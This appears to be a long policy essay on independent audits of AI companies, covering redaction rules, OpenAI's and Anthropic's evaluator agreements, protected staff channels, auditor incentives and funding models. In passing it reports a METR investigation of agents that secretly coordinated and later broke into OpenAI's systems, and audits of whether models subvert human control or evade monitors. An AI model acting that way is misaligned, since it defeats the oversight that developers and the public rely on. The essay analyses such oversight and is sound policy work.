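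An auditor could also count redactions separately for favourable and unfavourable findings. Suppose a company removes evidence from four of a report's 40 favourable findings (10%) and 12 of its 20 unfavourable ones (60%). Failures may take more confidential detail to describe, which could explain part of the difference, but the company should have to explain the rest.

Putting expiry dates on redactions would also help. A planned release date, for example, stops being secret on the day of the release. If the company still objects to publishing the passage after that, it probably had another reason for removing it.

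The best check on a company's redactions is an outsider who has read both the redacted and unredacted versions and can judge whether the public one gives a fair impression. That matters more to readers than the reason for each cut. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of an early sabotage report, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

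A company can have a good reason for every redaction and still publish a misleading report. Suppose a developer describes 20 cases in which its monitors caught an agent misbehaving, but withholds five that the monitors missed, because the details would help someone misuse its models. A rule that bans only redactions meant to hide bad news would allow all five, but readers would overestimate the monitoring. It is therefore better to judge redactions by their effect on the report's conclusions, as METR does in its redaction statements. Where the company can't safely release the evidence, the auditor should be free to say how it would affect the conclusions. Here the auditor could report that the monitors caught 20 of 25 cases, without describing the five failures.

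### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced the four agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of the assessors, METR and Apollo Research, had worked with OpenAI before on dangerous or deceptive behaviour in models. Transluce is a non-profit that studies how models behave. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, which means explaining a model's behaviour from its internal activity. The table draws on OpenAI's announcement, the assessors' statements, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones.

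| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, a test of its monitors | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Models' internal activity during training |
| Duration | Four months | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally | Six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 | A continuing collaboration |
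| Access | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that one run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, in Goodfire's words |
| Contact with staff | Employees whom OpenAI has authorised | Discussions as the work requires, under OpenAI's general terms | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
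| Publication | Two reports, subject to redaction | Findings, under OpenAI's general terms | One report, subject to redaction, with no results on internal-only models | Findings as the work proceeds |

METR can set its own priorities within the training run. But Mother Jones noticed a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed in October.

Goodfire's assignment hardly counts as an audit, because its main job is to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the assignment to contract work, though he welcomes the help. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

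Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public account of a dispute procedure. Transluce first takes disagreements to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive the unredacted report. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but is still part of the organisation under assessment.

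Transluce will also publish its requests for further access and OpenAI's answers, but it is not allowed to publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the worst behaviour appears in such a model, Transluce will report it to the committee but not to the public.

### Apollo's terms in detail

Six people from Apollo are to work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine four claims about subversion, which here means a model undermining the methods that keep it, or its successors, under human control:

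- OpenAI's training did not encourage subversion.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo's first report will cover training, and the second will cover the other three claims. Each is to include the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

OpenAI limits Apollo's access to agreed claims, models and periods. It may withhold information that is technically infeasible to share, would create a security risk or is intellectual property, as UA.News reported in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It promised not to withhold data merely because the data might make it look bad. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable", in Apollo's words (quoted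 by Mowshowitz).

The word "simply" leaves a gap in this rule, because OpenAI can still remove something that is both confidential and unfavourable. Apollo can protect itself by using its right to describe the limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". It may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to check them. In the worst case, Apollo could write that it doubts one of the four claims and that OpenAI has removed the evidence.

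Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a weekend. Apollo could check the monitoring records for a gap and report any it found. Without access to those records, it would have to ask OpenAI to attest to the outage. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions.

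The rule sensibly keeps rumours and honest mistakes out of published reports. But asking for an attestation reveals to OpenAI what somebody has said. OpenAI chooses the employees Apollo may talk to, and formal conversations must go on record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). If only three people knew about the weekend, OpenAI could easily guess which of them had mentioned it.

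### The dispute over employee-like access

Critics compared these terms with the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research non-profit Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said an employee would be unlikely to work under such rules. If somebody outside the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

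The assessors largely agree with the critics. Transluce states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Seven weeks before the agreements, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside testers need the same level of access as an employee. Apollo reasoned that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

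OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships and share what it learns. It also said that assessors may ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. The reply is partly fair, but a company doesn't need an industry standard to let an assessor read Slack. Better reasons for caution are that internal messages contain personal matters and legal advice. The company's lawyers could remove the legal advice, and an auditor could then search the messages on a company machine.

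The disagreement became public again in early December. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that talks were continuing. Chen said assessors have access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo can ask for more.

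Infobae reported that neither side publicly named a request OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell where the limit is. Both accounts could be true, because the largest reinforcement learning run is a great deal of material but only one stage in the training of one model. If Apollo saw only that stage, it might be able to say whether the stage encouraged subversion, but it could say little about OpenAI's other training or how models behaved during internal use. Nightingale's researchers expect Apollo to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

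### The dismissals of October 2026

Contact between employees and auditors had already caused a crisis at OpenAI. In early October the company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that they were dismissed for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

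OpenAI said an internal investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company added that the breach went beyond what the three researchers had described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It gave no details because it generally keeps such matters private.

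Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done or when, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies.

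The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify pulling back from METR. The November agreement suggests that it didn't, although METR got less than it had proposed. The three also warned in an open letter that the dismissals were having a chilling effect on their former colleagues, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The dismissals could have that effect whoever is right, because an engineer who knows that OpenAI dismissed METR's main contact, but not exactly why, has good reason to tell the next auditor as little as possible.

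### A protected channel for staff

An auditor needs a way to hear about a faulty monitor from the engineer who noticed it, and the company needs to know that the engineer won't reveal its training methods in the same conversation. A protected channel could meet both needs.

The company would name two or three auditors who have signed its confidentiality agreement. Any employee could talk to them without asking permission about anything relevant to the claims under audit, and the company would agree in advance not to treat this as a leak. A short written list would set out what stays off limits, such as passwords, customers' data and training methods with no bearing on the claims. Talking to a journalist, a rival or any other outsider would remain a breach.

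The auditors would also have to avoid exposing their sources. They could interview all 20 members of a 20-person team, so that nobody stands out for having talked. If they heard about a weekend without monitoring, they could ask for the whole quarter's records. They would keep their interview notes and give a sealed copy to an independent committee. If the company later accused somebody of leaking secrets to the auditors, the committee could open the notes from that person's interview. Such notes might have settled whether Korbak told METR anything improper, though not whether OpenAI had other grounds for dismissing him.

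The company would give the committee its reasons in writing before disciplining anyone who had used the channel in the past year, but it could still dismiss a real leaker.

An employee with a grudge could use the channel to spread a false story. Apollo's publication rule, which requires either proof or an attestation, would keep the story out of the report, and the auditors would lose only the time spent checking it. Retaliation is harder to prevent, because a manager can pass someone over for promotion without giving a reason, and no clause will reliably catch that. The channel also adds some risk that secrets get out, so only a few auditors should have access to it.

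### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation shows how much an audit can miss if it ends too soon. OpenAI invited two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR, for two days at the end of July. METR's first report raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, so the three returned for two days in early August. In their second report, they noted that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them for another two days in mid-August and gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

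On the third visit, the investigators learned that a recurring word in the agents' messages was the name of an agent, usually one that had done much to organise the others. They had mistaken it for the name of a phase in one of the agents' projects. If the investigation had ended after two or even four days, METR might have misread the role of one of the main participants.

By the end, the three investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Each investigator would have had to read about 72 transcripts a day to finish them all while on site. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as "often-unreliable". Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, as Mother Jones reported.

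Some of METR's figures therefore have wide margins of error. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that nine had received assignments originating with one coordinating agent. With a sample that small, the true share could be from about 15% to 50%. Auditors who rely on AI for analysis could at least measure how often it is wrong. If they read 100 transcripts themselves and found mistakes in ten of the AI's summaries, the error rate for the whole set would probably be between 5% and 18%.

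OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July. METR did not examine earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's systems, or OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat. It didn't see OpenAI's report on the attack before publication either.

The visits still gave the public an outside account, within seven weeks of the attack, of how about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate and some 700 of them had joined in. According to The Decoder, METR says that a full investigation, which would look for causes in training and test whether the remedies work, could take weeks or months, while narrower ones can establish basic facts sooner. A few days on site are enough for a first account of an incident if the investigators can come back to fill gaps they find while drafting.

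### Clauses for a model access agreement

A single evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill can't easily insist on better terms. A task force could publish a model agreement, so that a developer offering weaker terms would have to explain why. Each of these clauses addresses a problem in one of the cases above.

1. The agreement names the claims, models and training runs that the audit covers. If the company narrows the list later, the auditor may publish the change. Apollo and OpenAI were still arguing about scope weeks after announcing their pilot.
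2. The auditor publishes a log of its access requests and the company's answers. Transluce has this right already. In the Apollo dispute, nobody outside could tell what OpenAI had refused.
3. The company gives a subject, a reason and an expiry date for every redaction, and it may not remove a result. Apollo's terms let OpenAI remove the evidence for an unfavourable finding if the evidence is also confidential.
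4. The auditor may say how the withheld evidence affected its conclusions. OpenAI can redact evidence from Apollo's reports, and this right, which Apollo already has, lets it warn readers that something important is missing.
5. The auditor may describe serious findings about internal models in general terms after a fixed delay, perhaps 90 days. Transluce may not publish any such results.
6. Employees may speak to named auditors without approval, and the auditors keep the notes. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before it can talk properly with anyone who isn't on the approved list.
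7. The company gives an independent committee written reasons before it disciplines anyone who has spoken to the auditors. Korbak says he got none.
8. The auditor may return if its draft shows that data are missing, and it reports a measured error rate for any analysis done by AI. METR's later visits to OpenAI depended on the company's invitation.
9. The company has 30 days to comment, in writing, on errors of fact and confidential material only. The auditor files its first draft with the committee and may publish when the time is up. At OpenAI, the company's feedback extended to the tone of METR's report.

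## Who pays for audits and how payment affects findings

Even an auditor with every right in that model agreement might soften a finding in its first draft if it could lose its next contract over a harsh report, and the change would not appear in any log of redactions. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues named three possible payers: the audited companies, large firms in the industry and taxpayers. Donors have since become a fourth, and some people hope insurers will become a fifth.

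### A simple model of the auditor's choice

Suppose an auditor has found a serious fault and must decide whether to report it or play it down. Reporting it raises the chance of losing the client by *p*. If the client's future fees are worth *V*, honesty costs the auditor *pV* on average. Leniency also has a cost. With probability *q*, somebody later discovers that the auditor went easy on the company, and the auditor loses *L* in fines, lawsuits and departing clients. An auditor that cares only about money will report the fault when

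*qL* > *pV*.

Suppose an auditor finds a fault and expects $10 million in future fees from the client. Reporting the fault honestly would raise the chance of losing those fees by 50 percentage points, an expected loss of $5 million. Playing it down would carry a 5% chance of a $50 million loss if detected, an expected loss of $2.5 million. The auditor does better financially by playing the fault down, even though detection would cost five times what the client is worth.

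If a separate body assigns the auditors, the company can't replace one it dislikes. It might still complain to that body, so *p* falls to 5% rather than to zero. Reporting the fault now costs the auditor $0.5 million, and the same auditor reports it. The table adds other cases, all with invented figures.

| Case | Cost of honesty (*pV*) | Cost of leniency (*qL*) | What pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
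| The company chooses its auditor | $5m | $2.5m | Leniency |
| A separate body assigns the auditor | $0.5m | $2.5m | Honesty |
| The company chooses, but somebody reliably rechecks one audit in five | $5m | $10m | Honesty |
| A separate body assigns a small auditor that has only $5m to lose | $0.5m | $0.25m | Leniency |
| A separate body assigns an auditor that also has $100m of other business with the company | $5.5m | $2.5m | Leniency |

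The last two rows matter for AI. Many evaluators are too small to pay $50 million if a court ordered it. A large firm has more to lose from a scandal, but it may also sell other services to the company it audits. Even a 5% chance of losing $110 million of business outweighs the expected penalty.

The model leaves out conscience and professional pride, which keep many auditors honest even when dishonesty would earn them more. It also treats *V* as money, although an evaluator that charges nothing can still lose its access. METR takes no fees from companies, but it was slow to challenge redactions because it needed good relations with them.

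### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Economists have tested several of these remedies at once, on factories. Since 1996, following a High Court directive, certain highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire private auditors to measure their air and water pollution three times a year. A plant could drop its auditor after a year, according to IGC's *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?*

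Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year field experiment with this system. It covered 473 plants, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*. About half of them went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers and the state's pollution regulator changed four things:

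- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid each auditor a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They had independent agencies repeat the measurements for a random 20% of the audits.
- In the second year, they paid auditors a bonus for accuracy.

Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the old system systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. This pattern is suspicious in itself, because honest readings from hundreds of different plants would not cluster just below the limit.

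The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%, according to 3ie, which funded the evaluation. IGC says the researchers found no statistically reliable difference between the assigned auditors' reports and repeat measurements. The plants also polluted less. Gujarat's regulator made random assignment part of its official guidelines in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

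The blogger gulzar05 (2017) points out that the researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves and tied auditors' pay to accuracy when they changed who chose the auditors. In the model, random assignment and central payment lowered *p*, the repeat measurements raised *q*, and the bonus raised *L*, because a lenient auditor would forfeit it. The experiment is strong evidence that these changes work in combination, but much weaker evidence about how well random assignment would work alone or whether a government would keep paying for the rest.

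### What carries over from factories to AI

An AI company that chooses its auditor creates the same conflict of interest as a factory owner did in Gujarat. The company probably has more power over its auditor than the factory owner had, because AI auditors have fewer other clients to turn to.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to rechecking. A second inspector can put a probe into the same chimney and compare the readings at little cost. Some AI audits can be rechecked in a similar way. If an auditor runs 5,000 automated tests on a model and saves the prompts, the answers and the exact version of the model, a second auditor can repeat 1,000 of the tests in a few days. But repeating METR's three weeks inside Anthropic would be expensive, and the company's systems would have changed by the time a second team arrived. Two honest investigators might also disagree about how serious a weakness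 is, so a difference between their reports wouldn't prove that either had been lenient. Leniency is therefore least likely to be detected in the audits that depend most on judgement.

A task force could partly solve this problem by planting faults. The body that assigns auditors could ask a company to hide ten invented incidents in its monitoring records, then count how many the auditor reports. An auditor that reports only four is careless or lenient, and either is a good reason to assign it less work. This test wouldn't show how the auditor judges subtle risks, but it would cost far less than a second audit.

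Random assignment also requires enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and an existing profession of environmental auditors, whereas the White House accord has six signatories and only a few hundred specialists could audit them. If only one suitable organisation can test for biological risks, random assignment is impossible for that work. Where there are several, auditors should be chosen at random within each specialism, so that biologists aren't assigned to investigate a company's management.

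Gujarat's plants also had numerical limits to meet and a legal duty to let auditors in. AI companies without such a duty can refuse an auditor they haven't chosen, and they may have a good reason, such as doubting that the auditor can keep model weights safe. A sensible rule might let a company reject one auditor if it explains why in writing.

### Five sources of money

For each way of paying auditors, it helps to know who picks the auditor and who can stop the payments. Growth also matters because AI companies' spending and auditors' workload are both rising quickly.

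| Source | Who chooses the auditor | Who can cut the money | How the money grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audited company | The company | The company | Quickly, if the company wants it to |
| A pooled fund | The fund's managers | Member companies acting together | With the members' spending, if the formula says so |
| A government budget or levy | Officials | The legislature | Slowly from a budget, automatically from a levy |
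| Donations | The evaluator picks its projects, but the company decides whether to let it in | Donors | Unpredictably |
| Insurers or investors | Usually the insurer or investor | The same insurer or investor | With the number of policies or deals |

### Anthropic's payments to Accenture

Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September 2026 and agreed to pay for the work. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluation, which is not the same as paying an audit fee.

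Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly because the work was important and urgent, but that in the long term the money "should come from pooled or government sources", The Straits Times reported. The company had proposed the same in June, in its Advanced AI Framework, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. This admission is worth taking seriously because it goes against the company's convenience. Direct payment is quick, and the business that creates the risk pays for the evaluation. But Anthropic picks the evaluator and can stop paying it, as in the first row of the model.

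Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a bigger problem. In December 2025 the two companies set up an Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help other firms adopt Anthropic's Claude models, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use them, according to Anthropic (2025). Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). A report that frightened Claude's customers could therefore hurt Accenture's sales, even if Anthropic never complained.

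On the other hand, Accenture's size gives it a reason to audit honestly, since a scandal could drive away clients who have nothing to do with AI. But the risk of a huge loss doesn't deter a firm that thinks detection is unlikely, and it did not deter Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud.

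The Tribune reported that the deal is not exclusive, so Accenture can work for other developers and Anthropic can add other evaluators. This gives the findings a little protection from the influence of payment. An auditor with six similar clients depends less on the fees from any one, and several evaluators working on the same models can notice what one leaves out.

### The researchers' letter on independence

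On the day Anthropic announced the deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, published their open letter on embedded evaluators. They wanted evaluators to be "meaningfully independent", The Straits Times reported. Each of the letter's minimum conditions corresponds to a term in the model. If an AI company owned an evaluator, the evaluator's survival would depend on that company. A payment that depends on the findings is close to a bribe, and other significant business adds to *V*, as in the last row of the table of cases.

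The three conditions still allow a company to choose its own evaluator and pay it a fixed fee. The fee doesn't formally depend on the findings, but declining to renew the contract after a bad report has much the same effect. The model therefore predicts leniency even when an auditor has no other business with the company and no bonus at stake. A long contract that the company can't cancel would help for most of its term. If Anthropic had to keep an evaluator for five years, a harsh report in the first year would threaten only income four years away.

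Anthropic has given its most generous terms to METR, an evaluator it doesn't pay. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. By mid-October, six METR employees had the highest tier, with company computers and office space. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions from METR but can't veto its findings. Anthropic's other partnerships, including the one with Accenture, were at an earlier stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Those terms may improve, but for now the evaluator with the weakest financial ties has the most freedom to publish. Anthropic chose both METR and Accenture, though, and experts told Reuters that letting a company choose its evaluators also threatens independence.

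### A fund that several companies pay into

Koivula and Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund in July 2025. Leading AI companies would pay into it, perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, and the fund would select and pay the assessors. At 2025 levels, a top company spends between $19 billion and $100 billion a year, so it would owe roughly $10 million to $50 million. They say this is in the same range as the average audit fee of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Six such companies would contribute about $60 million to $300 million a year.

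An independent non-profit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund. This arrangement should also ease worries about competitors pooling their money. The companies' own Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. The Forum's AI Safety Fund, which the separate Meridian Institute ran at first, is a precedent. To qualify, an assessor would need a record of finding faults in models and strong security of its own. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period, as auditors of listed companies in the United Kingdom must. They would also have a protected way to report interference.

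The percentage is meant to make the fund grow with AI, but capital spending is an awkward base. A developer that rents its computers from a cloud company may have little capital spending, so it could run an enormous training project and owe the fund almost nothing. A charge based on total computing spending, whether the computers are bought or rented, would be harder to avoid.

The contributions that Koivula and Tlaie had in mind also look modest now, since Anthropic's expected $200 million a year is four times the largest of them. A rate of 0.05% therefore looks affordable, but a fund to pay for embedded teams at every large developer would probably need a higher one.

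A pooled fund prevents any one company from dismissing its own auditor, but the companies would still share an interest in lenient auditors. If an auditor developed a test that every member's models failed, no single company could punish it, but the members could press the fund's managers to drop the test or hint that contributions might fall the next year. The Straits Times reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned that a handful of organisations should not control oversight. That warning applies to a fund that the Forum starts. Members could reduce the danger by paying for three or five years in advance and having no vote on which assessors the fund hires.

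A voluntary fund also has a free-rider problem. Companies that don't join avoid the cost but still benefit if audits of their rivals reassure the public, and each company that stays out gives members a reason to leave.

### Taxes and levies

A government can deal with free riders by making everyone pay. It could fund audits through general taxation, as the United Kingdom does for its AI Security Institute, or collect a levy from AI companies and reserve the money for audits. California's proposed surcharge would not reserve its revenue for audits.

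Public money makes it possible to assign auditors without the companies' consent, so it is the closest match for the Gujarat reform. Civil servants do not have to do the testing themselves. METR, for instance, says it gets a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI for the European Union.

An ordinary budget adjusts slowly because legislatures usually vote on spending once a year, while AI companies replace their models within months. Legislators can also cut the budget, and an AI company that can't influence its auditor might find it easier to persuade them that the whole programme is wasteful. A levy with a fixed formula is safer. If a law took 0.2% of each developer's AI revenue, a company with $10 billion in AI revenue would pay $20 million. The payment would rise in proportion to revenue without a new vote, and it wouldn't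 depend on what the auditor found.

A levy gives officials power over the auditors, and governments have interests of their own. A government that wants its national AI companies to beat foreign competitors may not welcome a report that slows them down. An agency that buys AI systems for the army could be reluctant to fund an investigation of its supplier. The law could therefore have a body whose members serve fixed terms choose the auditors, and require it to publish every assignment.

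### Donations and the dispute over METR

Donors now fund much of the deepest auditing. METR raised roughly $71 million in commitments in six months, CNBC reported, more than five times the $13.6 million in contributions that its tax filing shows for all of 2024. The $71 million is about a fourteenth of what Anthropic alone expects to invest over five years, so donor funding is still small by the industry's standards.

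Pledges like these often cover several years, so converting them to a yearly rate can mislead. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubled the $71 million to get $142 million a year, which assumes that donors will pledge as much every six months. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the Audacious Project, which gathers donors for large projects, raised about $38 million in 2024 for work on detecting dangerous abilities in AI, of which METR was to receive about $17 million. METR's share was more than all the contributions it reported for that year.

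METR is limited by hiring as well as money. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* AI companies want the same people and can usually pay them more.

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it now refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. Barnes once wrote that METR was open to gifts from employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts stayed below half of its funding. METR does accept free use of companies' models, which is valuable, as the theft of about $600,000 worth of usage in March showed. A company could withdraw this access after an unfavorable report, so it would be better for METR to pay for the models out of its donations, or for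 companies to commit to free access for a fixed period.

Critics argue that the donations are themselves compromised. The Straits Times reported that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. In September the writer Kevin Bass made a more detailed claim, that METR depends on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested in Anthropic, through the grantmakers Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Protos reported the claim without verifying it. It also cited a Forbes estimate that Moskovitz and his wife had donated a stake of at most 0.8% in Anthropic, and that this stake could be worth more than $7 billion.

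Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in the couple's foundation and bring them no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, head of Coefficient Giving, said the shares had not gone to his organisation. METR's published list of supporters names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving. But the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds, so readers can't tell where all the money came from.

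Moskovitz's answer addresses personal profit but not the whole conflict of interest. A foundation that holds Anthropic shares can give away more if Anthropic prospers, so everyone who hopes for its grants has a slight interest in Anthropic's success. This is still a much weaker link than a contract. It would affect a report only if METR's staff expected harsh findings about Anthropic to displease a donor and the donor to give less as a result. Bass's account of the funding sources does not show that either is true. METR could resolve more of the dispute by publishing its large donors' AI shareholdings and limiting how much it takes from any one of them.

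Donors can also bias an evaluator in the opposite direction. Many people give to AI safety organisations because they fear a catastrophe, and a series of reassuring reports might make them think their money would do more good elsewhere. In the model, *p* would then be negative, because reporting a fault would make future income more likely, and the evaluator would be tempted to exaggerate. People who recheck donor-funded audits should therefore look for false alarms as well as missed faults.

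### Insurers and investors

Insurance has paid for safety inspections before. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, Koivula and Tlaie write. The association grew into the TÜV organisations, which now inspect products ranging from cars to medical devices. Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will one day charge lower premiums to AI companies that have had a credible audit.

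Involving insurers is attractive because an insurer loses money when an audit misses something. Suppose a policy pays up to $100 million and has a 2% chance each year of a claim for the full amount. The insurer expects to pay $2 million a year. If an audit leads to repairs that halve the risk, the insurer expects to save $1 million a year and could offer a discount of up to that much. It would also want a strict auditor, because a lenient one would leave it with risks it had not charged for.

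But an insurer with a $100 million policy limit would pay only $100 million even if an AI system caused $10 billion of damage, and the victims or the public would bear most of the rest. The insurer therefore has no financial reason to spend more on preventing a $10 billion disaster than a $100 million one. Koivula and Tlaie see a related difficulty because the worst AI risks, unlike car accidents, are global and affect everyone at once. They conclude that insurance needs strong liability laws behind it, since a company that won't have to pay for harm has little reason to insure against it. Insurers also have almost no record of AI catastrophes to use in setting prices, whereas they had many boiler explosions to learn from.

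Investors could commission audits before investing in a developer. They would want to know about faults that might ruin the company, but they might prefer to keep the findings private, and after investing they would share the company's interest in good news. Investors can also fund the auditors. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator that tests how models perform at industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August, according to CNBC. An auditing firm can grow quickly with that kind of money, but its investors will expect it to win customers, and AI companies have the most to spend on audits.

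### Regulatory markets and the example of credit ratings

In a regulatory market, which the 2020 report mentioned, companies would pay for audits and a government would oversee the auditors. In the version that Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed, AI companies would buy oversight from private bodies that the government licenses. If the government wanted, say, a very low risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, it could take away the licence of any body that failed to deliver this. The government would need to know whether the outcome was good enough, but it wouldn't have to design the tests.

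Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI governance, proposed a similar plan in 2025. Its licensed auditors are the independent verification organisations that California has since adopted. Developers who chose to take part would gain some protection from lawsuits. Keller Scholl writes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that Fathom left out Hadfield and Clark's idea that the private regulator could impose real penalties short of ending its contract. Without such penalties, an auditor can only sanction a developer by refusing certification, and it has to give up a client each time it does so.

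Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, starts from the same conflict of interest as the model. Without government oversight, he told CNBC, evaluators could come to depend on AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". The risk of losing a licence would discourage this. He also argues that private auditors working to public standards could separate technical facts from political decisions. Fortune (2026) published another argument for licensed auditors, in support of a bill in Congress to create them. Most experts on frontier AI safety now work for the companies that build it, and a market for verification would give such experts careers elsewhere, first as evaluators and auditors and eventually in insurance. This is an advantage over donations, which have not ended METR's trouble with hiring.

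Scholl, an independent policy analyst, thinks the plan would repeat the failure of the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid the agencies to rate the bundles. If an agency would not give the top rating, AAA, the bank could go to a more lenient competitor. The agencies had government certification too, but it did not help, because the penalties came about ten years later and were never large enough to threaten a firm's survival. An agency that refused to take part would have lost its share of a booming market immediately.

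Delay weakens the deterrent. If the auditor in the model discounts future money by 10% a year, a loss of $50 million in ten years is equivalent to a loss of about $19 million today (50 ÷ 1.1<sup>10</sup>). With a 5% chance of detection, the expected cost of leniency falls from $2.5 million to less than $1 million. Scholl notes that an accounting firm for FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, had to pay only $745,000. A fine of that size would not deter the auditor in the example even if detection were certain, because an honest report costs it $5 million.

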